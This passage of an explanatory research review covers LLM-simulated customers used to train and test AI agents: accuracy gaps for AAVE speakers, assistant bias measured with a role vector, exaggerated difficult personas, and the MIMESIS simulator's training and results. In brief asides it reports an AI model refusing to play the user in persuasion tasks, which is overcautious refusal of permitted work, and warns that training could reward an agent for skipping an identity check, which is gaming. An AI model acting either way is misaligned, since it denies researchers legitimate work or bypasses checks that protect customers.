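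Among Americans, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of white participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). This gap remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It widened with age, and among people aged 55 and over the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The calibration error was 11.7 points for Standard American English and 20.3 for AAVE. Differences between young participants in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were not significant.

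With AAVE speakers, the agent more often took the right kind of action but got the details wrong (39.0% of tasks, compared with 25.2%). The study doesn't establish whether the agent misunderstood their wording or the speakers passed on the instructions differently. If the wording was the cause, a developer who trains the agent only with the standard simulated customer won't notice the problem or give the agent practice in overcoming it.

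An agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% of the time with Sonnet 4.5.

### An assistant's habits inside the simulated customer

Researchers have long suspected that simulated users cooperate too much because the underlying models were trained as assistants. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in a model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer computes as the model processes text.

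They took 720 conversations between people and chatbots, spread evenly over 24 kinds of topic, and had Qwen3.5-9B write two reflections on each, one from the user's point of view and one from the assistant's. For each conversation $d$, they subtracted the activations at the start of the second reflection from those at the start of the first, then averaged the differences:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \left( h(d, \text{user}) - h(d, \text{assistant}) \right).$$

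Both reflections concern the same conversation, so its topic should largely cancel out. What remains, $\mathbf{v}$, is a direction from "assistant" towards "user". To steer the model, the researchers added this direction to its activations while it wrote:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the push is 30% as long as the activation itself.

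Given the goal of assembling flat-pack furniture, the unsteered model wrote a request that mentioned reviewing the manual, organising the parts and putting everything together "correctly and securely". When steered towards the user, it wrote only that it needed help and guidance. This steering raised an LLM judge's rating of how user-like the requests were from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5, while steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05.

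The researchers also found directions for 20 traits typical of assistants. Most of these pointed away from the user direction, with "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative" doing so most strongly. This supports the idea that cooperation is part of the assistant role and that an instruction to play a customer only partly overrides it. The user-role signal also weakened as simulated conversations went on, which would fit simulated customers who start out curt and gradually become helpful.

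The overlaps were modest, however, and "patient" was one of the few traits that leaned towards the user, so the vector may not explain simulators' excessive patience. Steering did make the model more likely to quit. In a test of predicting whether real users would leave a conversation, the steered model predicted an exit in 67% of conversations, up from 48% without steering. It predicted the right moment in at most 5.9% of cases, and with the strongest steering it often predicted that people would leave after the first reply.

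### Customers told to be difficult

A simpler remedy is to write the difficulty into the simulator's prompt. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that models take such instructions to unnatural extremes, an effect it calls directive amplification, and that these extremes vary greatly from model to model. Default simulators, which lack these instructions, matched real users' style only 6% to 8% of the time.

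When Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on what they had learned about people, some features moved closer to human behaviour. But on 50 tasks the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Jeong and colleagues found that steering also exaggerated the behaviour in a user's profile, by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real users.

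The lamp order shows how exaggeration could harm training. The real participant who played Aarav Anderson asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave them. If a simulated customer refused every time, no attempt that followed the rules could succeed. Under GRPO, the method Suh and colleagues used for their writing assistants, the agent learns nothing from a group of equally unsuccessful attempts. It would be worse if one attempt skipped the identity check, because the final database would look correct and training would make the agent more likely to skip the check again.

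*RealUserSim* bases its instructions on real behaviour to avoid exaggeration. It draws 7,275 profiles from more than 14,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. According to *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), the simulator's prompt includes a profile's demographic details, instructions on how to behave and sample messages. This should make the instructions more plausible, but a model can still exaggerate when it follows an instruction that describes a real person.

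### Learning to be a difficult customer

Phan and colleagues fine-tuned the simulator to produce difficult behaviour. They started from Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and trained them to predict the human's next message in 21.2 million examples from 62 collections.

The second step used 2,155 conversations in which people reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of each reply, whereas Naous, Boutilier and colleagues had relied on a model's guesses. The simulator learned to write such a thought privately before each message. Training on the thoughts also reversed some of the harm caused by training on messages alone. On one test, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model wrote a median of 540 words of reasoning before answering and got 60.7% right. After training on messages alone, it wrote 56 words and got 25.7% right. The finished simulator wrote 583 words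 and got 63.0% right.

For the third step, reinforcement learning, GPT-5.6 searched the same 2,155 conversations for awkward user behaviour and sorted it into 13 kinds. By far the most common was users judging a reply by a standard they had never stated. Others included adding requirements after the assistant had made progress, not answering its questions, insisting on something the rules forbid, and leaving before the matter was resolved. The simulator was trained on these behaviours in customer-support scenarios with a fixed support agent. A third of the scenarios included none of them, so that the simulator would not learn to be difficult in every conversation.

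A judge scored each conversation on four points: whether the behaviour appeared ($e$), whether it came at a sensible moment ($p$), whether it was natural ($n$), and whether it was consistent with the task ($c$). The reward was

$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}.$$

The reward was halved if the simulator announced the behaviour instead of showing it. The 9-billion-parameter model made such announcements in 41% of its first conversations, with lines like "as a frustrated customer, I will now...", but largely stopped within 50 training steps.

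Consistency with the task makes up only a tenth of this reward, so a simulated customer that behaves convincingly but gets the facts of the case wrong can still score 0.9. In the lamp task, the larger simulator exaggerated the customer's concern for privacy, repeatedly refusing to identify itself and finally asking for a transfer. The smaller one hesitated and then cooperated, much as the real participant had. Training a behaviour into the weights therefore does not rule out the exaggeration that written instructions cause.

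On average, the larger simulator was still a better guide to difficulty than GPT-5.5. Across difficulty levels, the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 when GPT-5.5 played the customer. Its communication style was slightly less human than GPT-5.5's, scoring 51.8 against 55.2. The difficulty results also depend on which agent people talked to. If people talked to GPT-5.2 and the simulators to the stronger GPT-5.5, a simulator that was harder than real people would look well calibrated.

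### What the agents learned

Phan and colleagues trained agents in a set of environments from *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025). One is adapted from τ-bench. In others, the agent has to plan a trip, change someone's mind, guess what a person is thinking of or work out a hidden rule for numbers.

Qian and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, first on conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides and then by reinforcement learning. Their usual simulated user was Qwen3-32B, because a stronger model cost too much. Agents trained with GPT-4o as the user generally did somewhat better, but GPT-4o also played the user in the tests, so those agents were tested with the same simulator they had trained with. Training with the cheaper simulator still carried over well to these tests. The trained 8-billion-parameter agent solved 18.2% of the customer-service tasks,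 while GPT-4o as the agent solved only 3.0% and the untrained Qwen3-32B none. The scores were low largely because Qian and colleagues had added an unfamiliar tool format, so much of the gain may have come from learning the format and little from learning to deal with customers.

Phan and colleagues trained two Qwen3-8B agents with the same learning method. GPT-5.5 played the user for one, and MIMESIS, their 9-billion-parameter simulator, played the user for the other. In tests with nine other simulators as users, the agent trained with MIMESIS had the higher overall score with each one.

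They also tried adding a coach. After each conversation, the coach reads the simulated user's private thoughts and next messages and writes notes on how the agent's replies could have been better, for example that a customer wanted to know the refund before agreeing. A copy of the agent that can see the note then rates each word of the original reply, giving it the weight

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

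where $\Delta$ is the change in the word's log-probability caused by the note and $\beta$ is 5. A word that the note makes one and a half times as probable gets a weight of 0.88, and one that it makes two-thirds as probable gets 0.12. Training then reinforces the words with high weights more strongly. The finished agent works without notes.

The table gives averages over the nine test simulators.

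| Agent | Overall score | Customer-service tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.5 | 2.4% |
| Trained with GPT-5.5 | 26.1 | 14.1% |
| Trained with MIMESIS | 29.5 | 15.6% |
| Trained with MIMESIS and a coach | 31.1 | 14.3% |

Training with GPT-5.5, the supposedly unsuitable simulator, produced an overall gain more than two-thirds as large as training with MIMESIS did. In customer service, MIMESIS led GPT-5.5 by 1.4 points, or about two tasks out of 165. Training with MIMESIS gave a higher score with five of the nine test simulators, the same score with two and a lower score with two. The coach raised the overall score but removed most of MIMESIS's lead in customer service.

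The overall score weights each environment by its number of test tasks, and nearly two-thirds of MIMESIS's lead came from two environments. In one, the agent has to find out what a user wants from a vague request, a skill that practice with secretive users should improve. The other is the game with the hidden number rule, where it is less clear why a more realistic user would help. MIMESIS's agent also scored three points higher at answering questions by searching the web, a task that involves no conversation with a user. Some of the lead may therefore come from luck in the training runs, or from general learning that has little to do with handling people.

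Nine test simulators also provide fewer than nine independent checks, because some simulators behave alike. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* compared 24 simulators and found that 30% of the pairs behaved very similarly. A simulator can also spoil a test by refusing its role. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in the persuasion tasks, so every agent scored zero on them.

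### Trained agents and real people

Phan and colleagues did not test their trained agents with people. The people in their comparisons had talked to an agent trained without MIMESIS. It is therefore unknown whether a real customer would notice any difference between the agent trained with MIMESIS and the one trained with GPT-5.5. The closest evidence from people is Suh and colleagues' study with 283 participants, which was about writing assistants.

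Qian and colleagues tested trained agents with people on only two guessing games. In one, the agent asks questions to find out what the user is thinking of. The 4-billion-parameter agent guessed correctly in 25 of 41 games with GPT-4o as the user and in 32 with people. The 8-billion-parameter agent guessed correctly in 23 games with GPT-4o and 32 with people. In the other game, which involves uncovering the hidden twist in a story, the smaller agent scored 0.18 with GPT-4o and 0.30 with people.

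In these games, people were easier partners than the simulator, the reverse of what happened in customer service. The simulator, GPT-4o, usually replied with little more than "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints, such as that an event happened "in the past, but not that far". Whether a simulated user is too easy or too hard depends on the task and on how freely it may answer. Qian and colleagues report human results only for trained agents, so we can't tell how much of the success with people was due to the training.
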